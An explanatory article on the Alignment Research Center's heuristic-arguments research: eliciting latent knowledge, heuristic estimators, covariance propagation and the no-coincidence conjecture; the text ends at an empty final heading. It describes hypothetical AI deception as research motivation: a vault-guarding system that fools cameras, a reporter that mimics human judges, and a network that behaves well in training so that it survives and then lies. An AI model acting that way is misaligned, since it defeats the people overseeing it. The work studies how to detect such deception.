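# The Alignment Research Center's work on formal heuristic arguments since 2022: goals, results and doubts

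## What problem was ARC trying to solve, and why did it choose such an ambitious route?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021. (It is unrelated to the ARC-AGI benchmark and the ARC Prize.) Since 2022 its researchers have bet that every striking thing a neural network does has an explanation, that a computer can work with that explanation even where no human could follow it, and that such explanations would expose a network that only appears to behave well. ARC calls these explanations heuristic arguments. They are formal, like proofs, but they yield best guesses that may later need revision. So far ARC can use methods of this kind to predict the average output of networks with random weights, with less computation than testing them would take. Nobody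 can yet do the same for the large trained networks that people use, and the case for the program depends on whether anyone ever will.

### Networks, averages and samples

A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers inside it, the weights. The simplest deep kind is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). It takes a list of n numbers, forms n different weighted sums of them, and puts each sum through a fixed nonlinear function φ. A common choice for φ is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The n results then go through another round of weighted sums, and so on. An MLP with two of these hidden layers computes

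M(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)),

where x is the input and each W is an n-by-n table of weights. The number n is the network's width. A network of width 256 with four hidden layers, a size that ARC has used in experiments, has five such tables and 327,680 weights, which is minute next to a commercial language model.

Developers start with random weights, choose a loss (a number that measures how bad an output is), estimate the average loss on some examples, and shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers that average. After very many such steps the network performs well, but nobody has designed the computation inside it.

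Many questions about a network are questions about its expected output, which is its average output over a given distribution of inputs. If the last step of the computation is a loss, the expected output measures how well the network performs. If the last step gives 1 when something catastrophic happens and 0 otherwise, the expected output is the probability of a catastrophe.

The usual way to find such an average is random sampling, also known as Monte Carlo, which means drawing N inputs at random, running the network on each, and averaging the results. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) call this approach "so natural that it is rarely questioned" in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Its squared error is, on average, the variance of a single output divided by N, so making the typical error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples.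 But the method works on any network and requires no understanding of what goes on inside.

Random sampling does badly on rare events. Suppose a network produces a dangerous output on one input in a million, and testers try 10,000 random inputs. There is a 99% chance that they see no dangerous output and estimate its probability as zero. That estimate is off by only a millionth, so its squared error is tiny. But if the same network handles a billion requests, it will produce the dangerous output about a thousand times. As a rule of thumb, testers who try N random inputs will usually miss an event much rarer than 1/N.

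### A vault whose cameras a thief can fool

ARC's first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), started from a different weakness of testing. Somebody has to judge the outputs, and a capable network might produce bad outputs that look good to the judge. The report illustrates this problem with a story about a vault.

In the story, an AI system runs a building full of sensors and actuators that protect a diamond. Its core is a predictor, a trained network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the cameras will show afterwards. People rate the predicted footage, and the system searches for action sequences whose predicted footage they would rate highly. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage, and the search may well settle on a plan that swaps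 the diamond for a fake or feeds the cameras a false picture. Adding cameras helps only until the search finds a plan that fools those too.

Yet the predictor has to take the tampering into account somewhere in its computation, or it could not forecast what the cameras will show once they no longer show the room. This is the "latent knowledge" of the title. The paper does not formally define knowledge, but its informal criteria include that some feature of the network's computation reliably tracks the fact, and that this tracking is why the network achieves low loss. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting the network to report such facts when its outputs alone could mislead us.

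The obvious method is to add a second output to the predictor, called a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on easy scenes, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it also answers truthfully in hard ones.

Two different reporters would do perfectly in this training. One is the direct translator. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is and converts that into "inside the vault" or "in a robber's pack". The other is the human simulator, which uses only the actions and the footage to work out what a person would conclude. In easy scenes the person is right, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. In a hard scene with doctored footage, the human simulator answers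 that the diamond is safe. The training data give the direct translator no advantage, and if the people who label the data ever make a mistake, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it copies the mistake.

### The builder, the breaker and the worst case

ARC approached this as a game with two roles. A builder proposes a training strategy, and a breaker describes a network that the strategy might produce and that would behave badly. The breaker's story must be coherent and consistent with what we know, but it need not be likely. The builder may contest the story. If it survives, the strategy fails and the builder must propose another. A strategy also fails if it needs much more computation than ordinary training. Christiano had described much the same method in his essay *My research methodology* (2021), in which he alternates between inventing an algorithm and inventing a plausible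 story of how it goes wrong.

In one round, the builder addresses a problem with the easy scenes, where the labels come from people who only watch. The builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to deceive the onlookers, and write the labels. If the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a human might think of, the operator might exploit one while the onlookers check three others and conclude that all is well. A reporter that imitates the onlookers then gets the answer wrong and incurs a higher loss, while the direct translator gets it right.

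The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates an onlooker who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter finds the ninth and fits the operator's labels, but it still uses only human knowledge. When the vault's AI devises an attack that relies on a transistor effect no human understands, this reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues tested nine strategies in the game in the body of their report. Some of the later ones left the labels alone and penalized the wrong kind of reporter directly. One option was to penalize complexity, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how humans think, while the direct translator needs only a sort of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. The breaker's answer is that the human model has a fixed size, but the dictionary may grow without any obvious limit as predictors get bigger and stranger,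 so at some point the simulator becomes the simpler of the two. All nine strategies met a counterexample, though the team thought a couple of the counterexamples were shaky, especially those against penalties on slow or inconsistent reporters.

A method that survives this game would be a worst-case solution, meaning that it would work for every network that training could plausibly produce. ARC set this high bar for two reasons. It feared that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find a replacement. Experiments on weaker models would not reveal this, because the failure does not occur in them yet. ARC also suspected that a worst-case solution might be easier to work on than a less ambitious one. Thinking of one way a method could fail takes much less time than building and testing it, and a method that must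 work everywhere must work in simple toy cases, which a researcher can reason about on paper.

The natural objection is that the breaker's networks are unrealistic, because no real network does tidy inference over a diagram of linked facts, which is how the ELK report has both the predictor and the human reason. Christiano replied in *My research methodology* that powerful networks will probably contain steps like these among many others, and that he had not seen an alignment method that works because a network is messy. This seems right, but it doesn't help with methods that would succeed because real networks happen to have some convenient structure, and the Alignment Research Center grants on its website that it may miss those completely. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, raises a practical objection too, that ELK made philosophical sense but was hard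 to turn into experiments on current models.

Christiano has always presented the route as uncertain. In the ELK report he put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. In his essay he guessed there was an even chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only empirical work would matter. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he in effect treats the work as a backup plan. He puts the chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%, and gives ARC roughly a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. A 10% chance can be worth pursuing if few others are preparing for that breakdown, but the argument depends heavily on the estimate, which is a personal judgement.

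### From honest answers to explanations

ARC worries most about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it expects this to help it pursue other aims later. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) describes a hypothetical network that is trained to predict videos but comes to care about the number of paperclips in the world. During training it predicts accurately because it concludes that it would not survive otherwise. After release it gives false predictions whenever they would help a robot rebellion that would lead to more paperclips. No amount of sampling from the training inputs would distinguish this network from an honest one, because both behave the same way on those inputs.

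This is a worse form of the vault problem. An honest policy and a dishonest one have the same loss, so training needs some basis other than behaviour for preferring the honest one. The example looked speculative in 2022, and the part about paperclips still does. But one of its preconditions now holds. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that AI systems are already fully aware when someone is evaluating them.

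The idea that ARC went on to pursue appeared in an appendix to its ELK report. Any reporter that does well in training will give consistent answers. If it says the diamond is in the room at minute 10, it will nearly always say so at minute 11. The direct translator is consistent because the predictor models the world as containing objects that stay put, while the human simulator is consistent because it searches for a story that a human would find coherent. If a program could identify the reason for the consistency, training could reward the right one. ARC called this probably its most exciting approach but admitted that it could not say what a "reason" was. The crudest candidate for a reason was to run the whole computation on many inputs and observe that the pattern holds, which is just sampling. A better one would point to something inside the network, such as a large weight between a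 neuron that stands for "diamond present at minute 10" and another that stands for the same at minute 11.

By November 2022 ARC had moved almost entirely to this approach. For a predictor that resembles a detailed simulation of physics, ARC thought one could explain why diamonds tend to stay where they are, in some sense weaker than a proof from the weights, which it did not expect anyone to find. It hoped to then flag any new case in which the diamond appears on camera for an unusual reason.

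The first paper on what such an explanation might be appeared the same month. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from the default assumption that two quantities are unrelated until someone shows a relation. In autumn 2024 ARC turned to outputs too rare to show up in samples, with posts by Mark Xu on tail risk in September and Gabriel Wu on language models in October (*Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, LessWrong index). In November 2025 Eric Neyman announced a more concrete goal in ARC's *Competing with sampling*, which was to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. In May 2026 Wu and colleagues proved that this is possible for sufficiently wide MLPs with random weights, and in some of their experiments they beat sampling by a factor of more than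 100. ARC then opened a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms. Training adds structure to a network, and an estimator needs information about that structure. One of ARC's researchers wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) that, for this part of the work, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

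## What is a heuristic argument, and can it be made precise?

Mathematicians often have a good idea of an answer long before anyone can prove it. One way they reach it is by presuming that two things are unrelated until shown otherwise. In a 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues asked whether a computer program could apply this presumption of independence by fixed rules, much as a proof checker applies the rules of logic. The mathematician Terence Tao had described nearly the same principle in a 2012 blog post, but nobody had turned it into a general procedure.

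### Counting twin primes

The paper's leading example estimates the number of twin primes (pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13) up to a large number N. By the prime number theorem, a random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The probability that x and x + 2 are both prime is very hard to calculate. But if we presume that the two events are independent, we can multiply their probabilities to get 1/(ln N)², and therefore about N/(ln N)² pairs. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, so the argument suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes. Mathematicians had not proved this when the paper appeared.

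The estimate is a little off, because divisibility by small primes affects x and x + 2 together. The two numbers are either both odd or both even, so the chance that both are odd is 1/2, not the 1/4 that independence gives, and the estimate should double. Neither number is a multiple of 3 only when x leaves remainder 2 on division by 3. The chance of that is 1/3, compared with 4/9 under independence, so the estimate should fall by a quarter. The same reasoning for 5 lowers it by another sixteenth. The corrections shrink quickly for larger primes, and all the corrections together multiply the original estimate by about 1.32.

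The corrected estimate can still be wrong by chance. It predicts about 1.6 pairs between 10,000 and 10,100, and there are four. It can also be wrong because the argument left out a relation that somebody later notices. The same naive reasoning about x and x + 1 would have predicted, with probability 1, infinitely many pairs in which both numbers are prime, until someone noticed that one of the two is always even. So the probabilities from a heuristic argument measure only the uncertainty due to chance, not the risk that the argument left something out.

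Fermat's last theorem is an example of how large a revision can be. The theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s, is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If we treat the sums aⁿ + bⁿ and the powers cⁿ as unrelated sets of numbers, we get a 2.8% chance that there is any solution for n = 4. Checking a = 6 by hand lowers this to 2.3%, and allowing for the scaled-up copies of every solution lowers it to 1.4%. Two corrections for how fourth powers are distributed raise it to 2.2%. Checking a modest number of further cases then makes it almost certain that there are no solutions.

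For n = 3, the naive argument implies that solutions almost certainly exist, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. There are none in that range, which had a probability of about 5% under the argument. The explanation is an algebraic identity that turns any solution into a larger one. A careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. This lowers the estimated probability that solutions exist from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues point out that the identity is much easier to find than a proof of the theorem.

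Such dramatic reversals seem to be rare. In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either, but the naive heuristic predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread, and Noam Elkies found one in 1988.

Unlike a proof, which is final once a checker accepts it, a heuristic argument always stays open to additions. ARC thinks neural networks need arguments of this kind. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains that a proof about a network has to allow for every way in which the network's parts might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. These worst-case allowances add up until the guarantee is too loose to be useful. In an image network, for example, a neuron that detects curves might feed a later neuron that also detects curves. To prove that the later neuron responds to curves, one would have to show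 that no other neuron cancels the signal. People who study networks usually assume that there is no such neuron until somebody finds one, and ARC wants to make that assumption a formal rule.

### An estimator and the properties it should have

A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof and either accepts or rejects the proof. A heuristic estimator, written G, takes a formally defined quantity Y and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ, and always outputs a number, its best guess G(Y | π₁, …, πₙ). It takes a set because one proof settles a question, whereas different heuristic arguments may support different estimates. G does not look for arguments itself, so its estimate is only as good as the arguments it is given.

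*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small sum. Let Y be the total of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digits are calculated, each could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so G should output 20 × 4.5 = 90. Given an argument showing that the digit for √101 is 5, G should raise its estimate to 90.5. Adding an argument showing that the digit for √102 is 4 should bring the estimate back to 90. Given all twenty arguments, G should output the true total, 78.

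The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a fixed number is that number. |
| Linearity | With the same arguments, G(aX + bY) = a·G(X) + b·G(Y). |
| Respect for proofs | For any proof that Y ≥ 0 there is an argument that keeps the estimate of Y at 0 or above, whatever other arguments G receives. |
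| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on Y leaves the estimate unchanged. |
| Order and repetition | Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing. |
| Presumption of independence | If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY) = G(X)·G(Y). |

The rules on irrelevant arguments and on independence are informal, because the paper doesn't define "irrelevant" or "a reason to think". The list still excludes some plausible estimators. Suppose an estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds, and outputs the midpoint of the best bounds. Let A and B be complicated quantities, and suppose we can prove nothing about them except that each is 0 or 1. Then AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) are each provably 0 or 1, and the estimator gives 1/2 for all four. The four quantities always add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2, so linearity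 fails.

Christiano and colleagues don't require every argument to bring the estimate closer to the truth, because they don't think even an ideal estimator could do this. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has moved the estimate further from the truth.

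This lets people manipulate G's estimate by choosing which arguments to give it. The paper gives the example of an infinite sum whose terms shrink slowly and have random signs. The sum almost surely converges to a finite value, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity. By computing only positive or only negative terms for G, someone can push its estimate as high or as low as they like. A debate between the two sides doesn't solve the problem, because if positive terms are rarer but twice as large, each argument for a high value moves the estimate further than each argument for a low one, and the estimate grows without limit. The team thought this problem was confined to badly behaved quantities, and said that if it were general it would put the whole project in question.

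The definition of an estimator also covers random sampling, since sampling takes a quantity and outputs a guess, but ARC does not want to include it here. Suppose Y is a sum of 2²⁵⁶ terms, G's default estimate for each is 0, and someone computes 1,000 of them at random and finds that every one is 7. Sampling treats the computed terms as representative and raises the estimate to 7 × 2²⁵⁶. What the paper calls a deductive estimator raises it by 7,000, the sum of the computed terms. Sampling is almost certainly much closer to the truth in this case, but it gives no clue why the terms are 7. ARC's researchers could not formally define the distinction between sampling and deductive estimation. Banning randomness would not capture it, for example, because one can sample with a fixed list of random-looking inputs.

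### Mean propagation and covariance propagation

As an example of how an estimator might work, let Y be the average output of a circuit on random inputs. A circuit is a fixed series of simple operations, so a neural network is a very large circuit.

The simplest method, mean propagation, goes through the circuit one operation at a time and estimates the mean of each intermediate value. For a sum, it adds the two means, which introduces no new error. For a product, it multiplies the two means, which is right only if the factors are uncorrelated, so this step relies on the presumption of independence.

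Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be coin flips that each come out as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and consider the circuit

(x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃).

AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so on 0s and 1s it is the same as multiplication. Here a is x₁ AND x₂, b is x₂ AND x₃, and the output is a AND b. Mean propagation gives means of 1/2 for each coin, 1/4 for each of a and b, and 1/16 for the output. But the output is 1 exactly when all three coins come up 1, which has probability 1/8. The estimate is half the true value because mean propagation treats a and b as independent, even though both depend on x₂.

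Covariance propagation repairs this. Along with the means it tracks the covariance of pairs of values, Cov(u, v) = E[uv] − E[u]·E[v], which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. (E stands for the average.) The mean of a product uv is then exactly E[u]·E[v] + Cov(u, v). The method also needs the covariance of that product with any third value w, and for this it uses

Cov(uv, w) = Cov(u, w)·E[v] + Cov(v, w)·E[u].

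This formula is exact if the three values jointly follow a bell curve. Otherwise it is a guess that leaves out any relation involving all three at once, so it extends the presumption of independence from pairs to triples.

In the example, the variance of x₂ (its covariance with itself) is 1/4. The formula gives Cov(a, x₂) = 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and then Cov(a, b) = 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16. The estimate for the output becomes 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/16 = 1/8, which is correct.

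The number of pairs grows with the square of the circuit's size, so a circuit with a million operations has about half a trillion. Christiano and colleagues therefore also describe a sparse version, which tracks only the pairs on a list and treats every other covariance as zero. This makes the word "argument" concrete, since an argument π is now a list of pairs. Given an empty list, the sparse method is mean propagation and outputs 1/16. Given a list with x₂ paired with itself, a paired with x₂, and a paired with b, it outputs 1/8. This second list is a formal way of pointing out that a and b share an input. Two people with different lists can merge them into one argument.

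The paper has its own example of the same mistake, a three-input circuit that ends by checking whether exactly one of two AND gates outputs 1. Treating the gates as independent gives a probability of 30/64, but the true probability is 2/8 because the gates share an input and often agree. In the team's experience, covariance propagation often gave much more reasonable estimates than mean propagation on small random circuits and shallow neural networks, but the paper has no figures for this. It is also easy to build circuits on which covariance propagation does worse than no analysis.

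### Squares with a negative average

Sparse covariance propagation breaks one of the six rules, that an estimator should respect proofs. Suppose X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and the list contains the pairs (X, Y) and (Y, Z), each with covariance 0.9. The pair (X, Z) is missing, so the method treats its covariance as 0. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2, even though it is trivial to prove that a square is never negative.

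This case has a good fix. X and Z both track Y closely, so a more sensible default for their covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which changes the estimate to 0.42. The problem also arises for statistics that involve more than two variables at a time. An appendix extends the method to these with a version called cumulant propagation, which has every property on the list except respect for proofs. The authors knew of no way to fix this without making the computation exponentially slower. They could round every impossible negative estimate up to zero, but that discards the information behind the estimate and, in its simple form, breaks linearity.

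As of 2022 the authors knew of no estimator with all six properties. The most telling part of the paper, it seems to me, is that three correlated variables and an incomplete list of their covariances are enough to produce the failure. Any short explanation of a large network will also be incomplete.

### Should an estimator be able to predict its own errors?

Two years later, ARC was looking for another property that might single out a sensible estimator. Christiano and colleagues started from the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. They modeled this on a person who reasons well with probabilities. If she expects tomorrow's evidence to raise her estimate, she already has a reason to raise it today, so her best guess about her future estimate must equal her present one.

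One way to formalize this is to ask G to estimate its own output. Let Π be a set of arguments and Π′ a smaller set taken from it. A property that the paper calls iterated estimation requires that

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′).

In the example with the square roots, the estimate after the digit for √101 is 90.5. G's estimate of what it will output once it also has the digit for √102 should again be 90.5, because there is no reason to expect that digit to be above or below average. A second property, error orthogonality, requires that G estimate no correlation between its error on Y and its estimate of any other quantity X, if both estimates use the same arguments. Otherwise, adding some multiple of the estimate of X could improve the estimate of Y.

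These properties are attractive but hard to use. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation just by checking whether the question has the form "what would G output given Π?" and, if so, returning its present estimate. It is not known whether an estimator could cheat this way and still satisfy linearity and respect for proofs. The properties also don't directly constrain estimates for simple inputs. Even the simplest equation that follows from them contains the code of G, so they are little help in designing a G.

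The authors therefore tried a version without self-reference, which they call accuracy. It replaces G's opinion of its own errors with the actual average error over some distribution D of similar problems. An estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor X if, on average over D,

E[ (Y − G(Y | Π)) · X ] = 0.

An estimator is accurate with respect to X if adding a multiple of X to it would not reduce its average squared error. When X is the constant 1, this means that the errors average out to zero. Suppose the problems are sums 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0. The errors of the estimator 3c₂ average out to zero, but the error is always 2c₁, which can be predicted from c₁, so the estimator is not accurate with respect to c₁.

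This suggests combining arguments by making a separate estimate from each and merging the estimates by linear regression, the standard way of finding the best weighted sum. But regression requires knowing how strongly the estimates correlate with one another, and the paper's first test case shows that computing these correlations can be intractable.

The test case is the average product of n random variables that jointly follow a bell curve. A classical theorem gives the exact answer as a sum over every way of dividing the variables into pairs, where each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. Four variables can be paired in three ways, but twenty can be paired in 654,729,075 ways. An argument here adds up a well-organized subset of the pairings, which can be quick even when the subset is huge. Merging two such arguments by regression requires knowing how many pairings they share.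 The authors proved that counting these is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm can do. They conjecture that no other efficient way of merging is exactly accurate either.

Approximate accuracy is easier, because one can estimate the overlap between two subsets by drawing random pairings from one and seeing what fraction belong to the other, then run the regression with that estimate. But the running time depends on how nearly the arguments duplicate one another, and in bad cases it is exponential.

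The second test case is the permanent of an n-by-n matrix. Each way of choosing n entries, with exactly one in every row and column, gives a product, and the permanent is the sum of these products. The presumption of independence yields three quick estimates, from the row totals, the column totals and the grand total. Combining them by regression is easy here, and the merged estimate is accurate, but it can take impossible values. For a 3-by-3 matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s, the permanent is 0 and the merged estimate is slightly negative, although a matrix with no negative entries cannot have a negative permanent.

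For tables without negative entries, a more natural merge is to multiply the row estimate by the column estimate and divide by the grand-total estimate. For a 2-by-2 table with two 1s in the top row and two 0s below, the three estimates are 0, 1/2 and 1/2, and the merge correctly gives 0. However, this merge is not accurate in the paper's sense, because accuracy is defined by what one could add to an estimate, and this method multiplies. The earlier merge is accurate in that sense, even though it gives impossible answers.

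A third problem, which the authors considered perhaps the greatest, is that somebody has to choose the distribution D. A statement about one particular network has no natural population of similar statements, and G is supposed to work from the arguments alone. The authors concluded that accuracy could not adequately replace the self-referential properties. They still thought some formal version of the principle ought to hold, but they had not found one that satisfied them.

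### Where the search stands

Neyman's doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), contains an estimator for circuits of yes-or-no operations that is linear and respects proofs. It expresses both properties as linear constraints on its estimates, then finds numbers that satisfy them all. However, an argument that carries no information can still change the estimates, which violates the rule on irrelevant arguments. The two properties alone therefore don't guarantee a sensible estimator, and the 2024 paper left open what to add to them.

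It also left open whether G should take a cherry-picked argument at face value or have to detect the selection. The no-coincidence principle, the idea that a persuasive heuristic argument exists for every striking mathematical regularity, is a separate question. Christiano and colleagues proposed to focus less on arguments in general and to model a network's internal values directly. For example, one could fit a bell curve to the values in each layer in turn, though they expected that explaining arbitrary behaviour would take much richer models.

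Nobody has found a general estimator with the properties ARC wanted in 2022. ARC has since made progress on narrower problems. It reports fairly general methods for averages of random products, and its 2025 goal of matching random sampling, known as the matching sampling principle, does not require an estimator that handles every mathematical expression. In 2026 ARC still listed an estimator that holds up against adversaries among the things it had to build.

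## Does every surprising regularity have an explanation?

The kind of estimator ARC wants can only use the arguments it receives. If a network behaved in some striking way for no reason, there would be no argument to give the estimator, and its estimate would stay wrong. So ARC also needs it to be true that striking mathematical patterns always have reasons. The mathematician Timothy Gowers defended a claim like this in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023).

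### Two facts about π

Gowers wanted to understand why mathematicians are so confident about some statements that nobody has proved. One of his examples is the claim that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would among random digits. The digit 7, for example, would make up a tenth of the digits, and 137 a thousandth of the three-digit strings. Mathematicians are nearly certain of this, but when Gowers wrote, they could not even rule out that the digits of π are all 0s and 1s from some point on.

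Gowers's case that π is normal rests partly on the 62.8 trillion digits computed by then, in which no one had found a pattern. He also argues that if π were not normal, there would have to be a reason for the bias, and nearly all the reasons he can imagine would have produced a clear bias within the first million digits. The claim that there would have to be a reason relies on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, that an "apparently outrageous coincidence" in mathematics always has a reason. He bases this principle on experience and does not try to prove it.

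The number e^(π√163) has a surprising regularity that can be explained. It equals 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, which is within a trillionth of a whole number. For an arbitrary expression of this kind, the odds against that are around a trillion to one. Number theorists can explain it by writing the number as a series that begins with the whole number 640,320³ + 744 and whose later terms are all tiny.

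The principle doesn't imply that every truth has a proof. The physicist Freeman Dyson gave Edge an example of a statement he thought was true but unprovable: reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five. This is no coincidence in Gowers's sense, because we would expect it if the digits of large powers of two behave like random ones.

The mathematician Doron Zeilberger questions the principle in *Opinion 90*. He writes that most of his colleagues take for granted that every coincidence has a reason, but that this belief is unproved and unprovable. The principle is hard to debate while "reason" and "outrageous" have no definitions.

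### Circuits that miss a target a million times over

In early 2025, ARC proposed a formal version in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. The paper is about reversible circuits, which can be run backwards as well as forwards. Such a circuit has 3n wires, each carrying a 0 or a 1. In each layer, the wires are randomly divided into groups of three, and each group goes into one of n gates. Each gate replaces its three bits using a rule chosen at random from the 40,320 one-to-one rules on the eight possible three-bit patterns. The bits on the wires after n² layers are the output. Different inputs always give different outputs, so the circuit shuffles the 2³ⁿ possible strings.

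ARC then picked a property, P, that such a circuit should almost never have. A circuit has P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

Take n = 20, which means 60 wires and 8,000 gates. About 1.1 trillion inputs end in twenty zeros. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of these inputs would have about a one-in-a-million chance of giving an output that also ends in twenty zeros. We would therefore expect about a million such cases, and property P requires that there be none. In general, the chance of this is

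(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 20, the chance that a random shuffle has the property is one in a number with more than 455,000 digits. The number of different circuits of this size has fewer than 70,000 digits. So if they all behaved like random shuffles, we would not expect even one to have the property.

Yet some circuits do have it. The simplest just flips every bit, so an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The structure of this circuit is the reason it has the property. ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture is that there is always some such structure, and that one can describe it briefly. More exactly, there is a checker V that takes a circuit C and a string of advice π, runs in polynomial time (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size), and meets two conditions:

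- For every circuit with property P, there is some π of polynomial length that makes V accept.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no π makes V accept.

This is much weaker than claiming that every truth has a short proof. A proof checker must never accept a false statement, but V may accept circuits that lack property P, as long as it rarely does. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n wires unchanged and scrambles the other 2n. Only 2ⁿ different cases then matter, each with a 2⁻ⁿ chance of hitting the target, so the probability that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. V must accept all such circuits that have the property, and it probably has no quick way to tell them from the rest. It would therefore accept any such circuit once the advice identifies the unchanged wires. V's acceptance shows only that property P would not be very surprising in that circuit, which may still lack it.

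If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which is roughly the claim that whenever a puzzle with easily checked solutions has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think this is false. ARC thinks the difference between rejecting 99% and rejecting 100% matters a great deal, because nearly all random objects look random but a few do not. If V only has to reject 99%, it can accept any circuit that looks odd, such as one with an unusual mix of gates, without working out whether the oddity produces the property.

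### The case for and against the conjecture

ARC chose reversible circuits after simpler settings turned out to be too easy. It first considered ordinary circuits that output 1 on every input, but there V could try a few random inputs, with no need for an explanation. Another version was about random graphs (points joined by random links) that contain far more triangles than chance would produce. ARC proved this version but found the reason it holds fairly uninteresting. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to longer polygons and to permanents. These proofs are mild evidence at best, since ARC moved on from these settings because they were not rich enough to test the idea.

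ARC also has some experimental evidence. In the discussion under *A computational no-coincidence principle*, it reported sampling small reversible circuits with property P and said one could see at a glance why each had it. ARC granted that this doesn't settle the question for large circuits. It guesses that the share of circuits with the property shrinks exponentially as n grows, so finding one by random sampling soon becomes impractical.

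The probability calculation also relies on the unproved assumption that random reversible circuits behave like random shuffles. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues, who study ways to hide how a program works, make a related assumption that builds on an earlier conjecture by Gowers. If random circuits turned out to have property P fairly often, a circuit with that property would no longer be an outrageous coincidence, and ARC says it would have to abandon its own conjecture.

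ARC itself reports that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One reader objected that some patterns in mathematics hold for a very long time before they fail, and some true statements have only astronomically long proofs, so it would be strange if the two never occurred together. ARC replied that a reason need not be a proof, and that V does not depend on any system of proof. The reader was not persuaded, and wrote that some things just happen to be true, with no simpler explanation.

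ARC replied by counting how many chances a coincidence has had. Ten bits can describe about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of some odd feature, about ten will have it, and those cases need no explanation. The principle applies only to events so unlikely that we would not expect even one among all the possibilities, which is why ARC chose a property as rare as P. The reader still expected the principle to fail, arguing that any formal system of heuristic arguments would have blind spots and that most true mathematical statements are arbitrary, with no explanation shorter than checking them. Counting chances deals well with arbitrary facts, such as a program that happens to stop after exactly 100 steps, but it doesn't rule out a large circuit that has property P because of a structure too intricate for any short advice to describe. ARC's evidence against such a circuit comes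 from Gowers's intuition and from small circuits.

Cryptography suggests another kind of counterexample. In *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, Vaintrob argues that methods for computing on encrypted data make it possible to build circuits whose surprising behaviour has a reason that nobody can detect without a secret key. This is one reason he expects any sufficiently ambitious version of the no-coincidence principle to be false or unprovable. He is less critical of ARC's approach than he once was. After a work trial of about three months there, he thought its attempt to merge logic and statistics was misguided. He partly takes this back after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and says he saw from the principle how logic and statistics might belong together.

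This seems to be a bigger problem for finding explanations than for whether they exist, because the conjecture requires only that suitable advice exist, and the advice can contain the key.

### Why nobody has settled it

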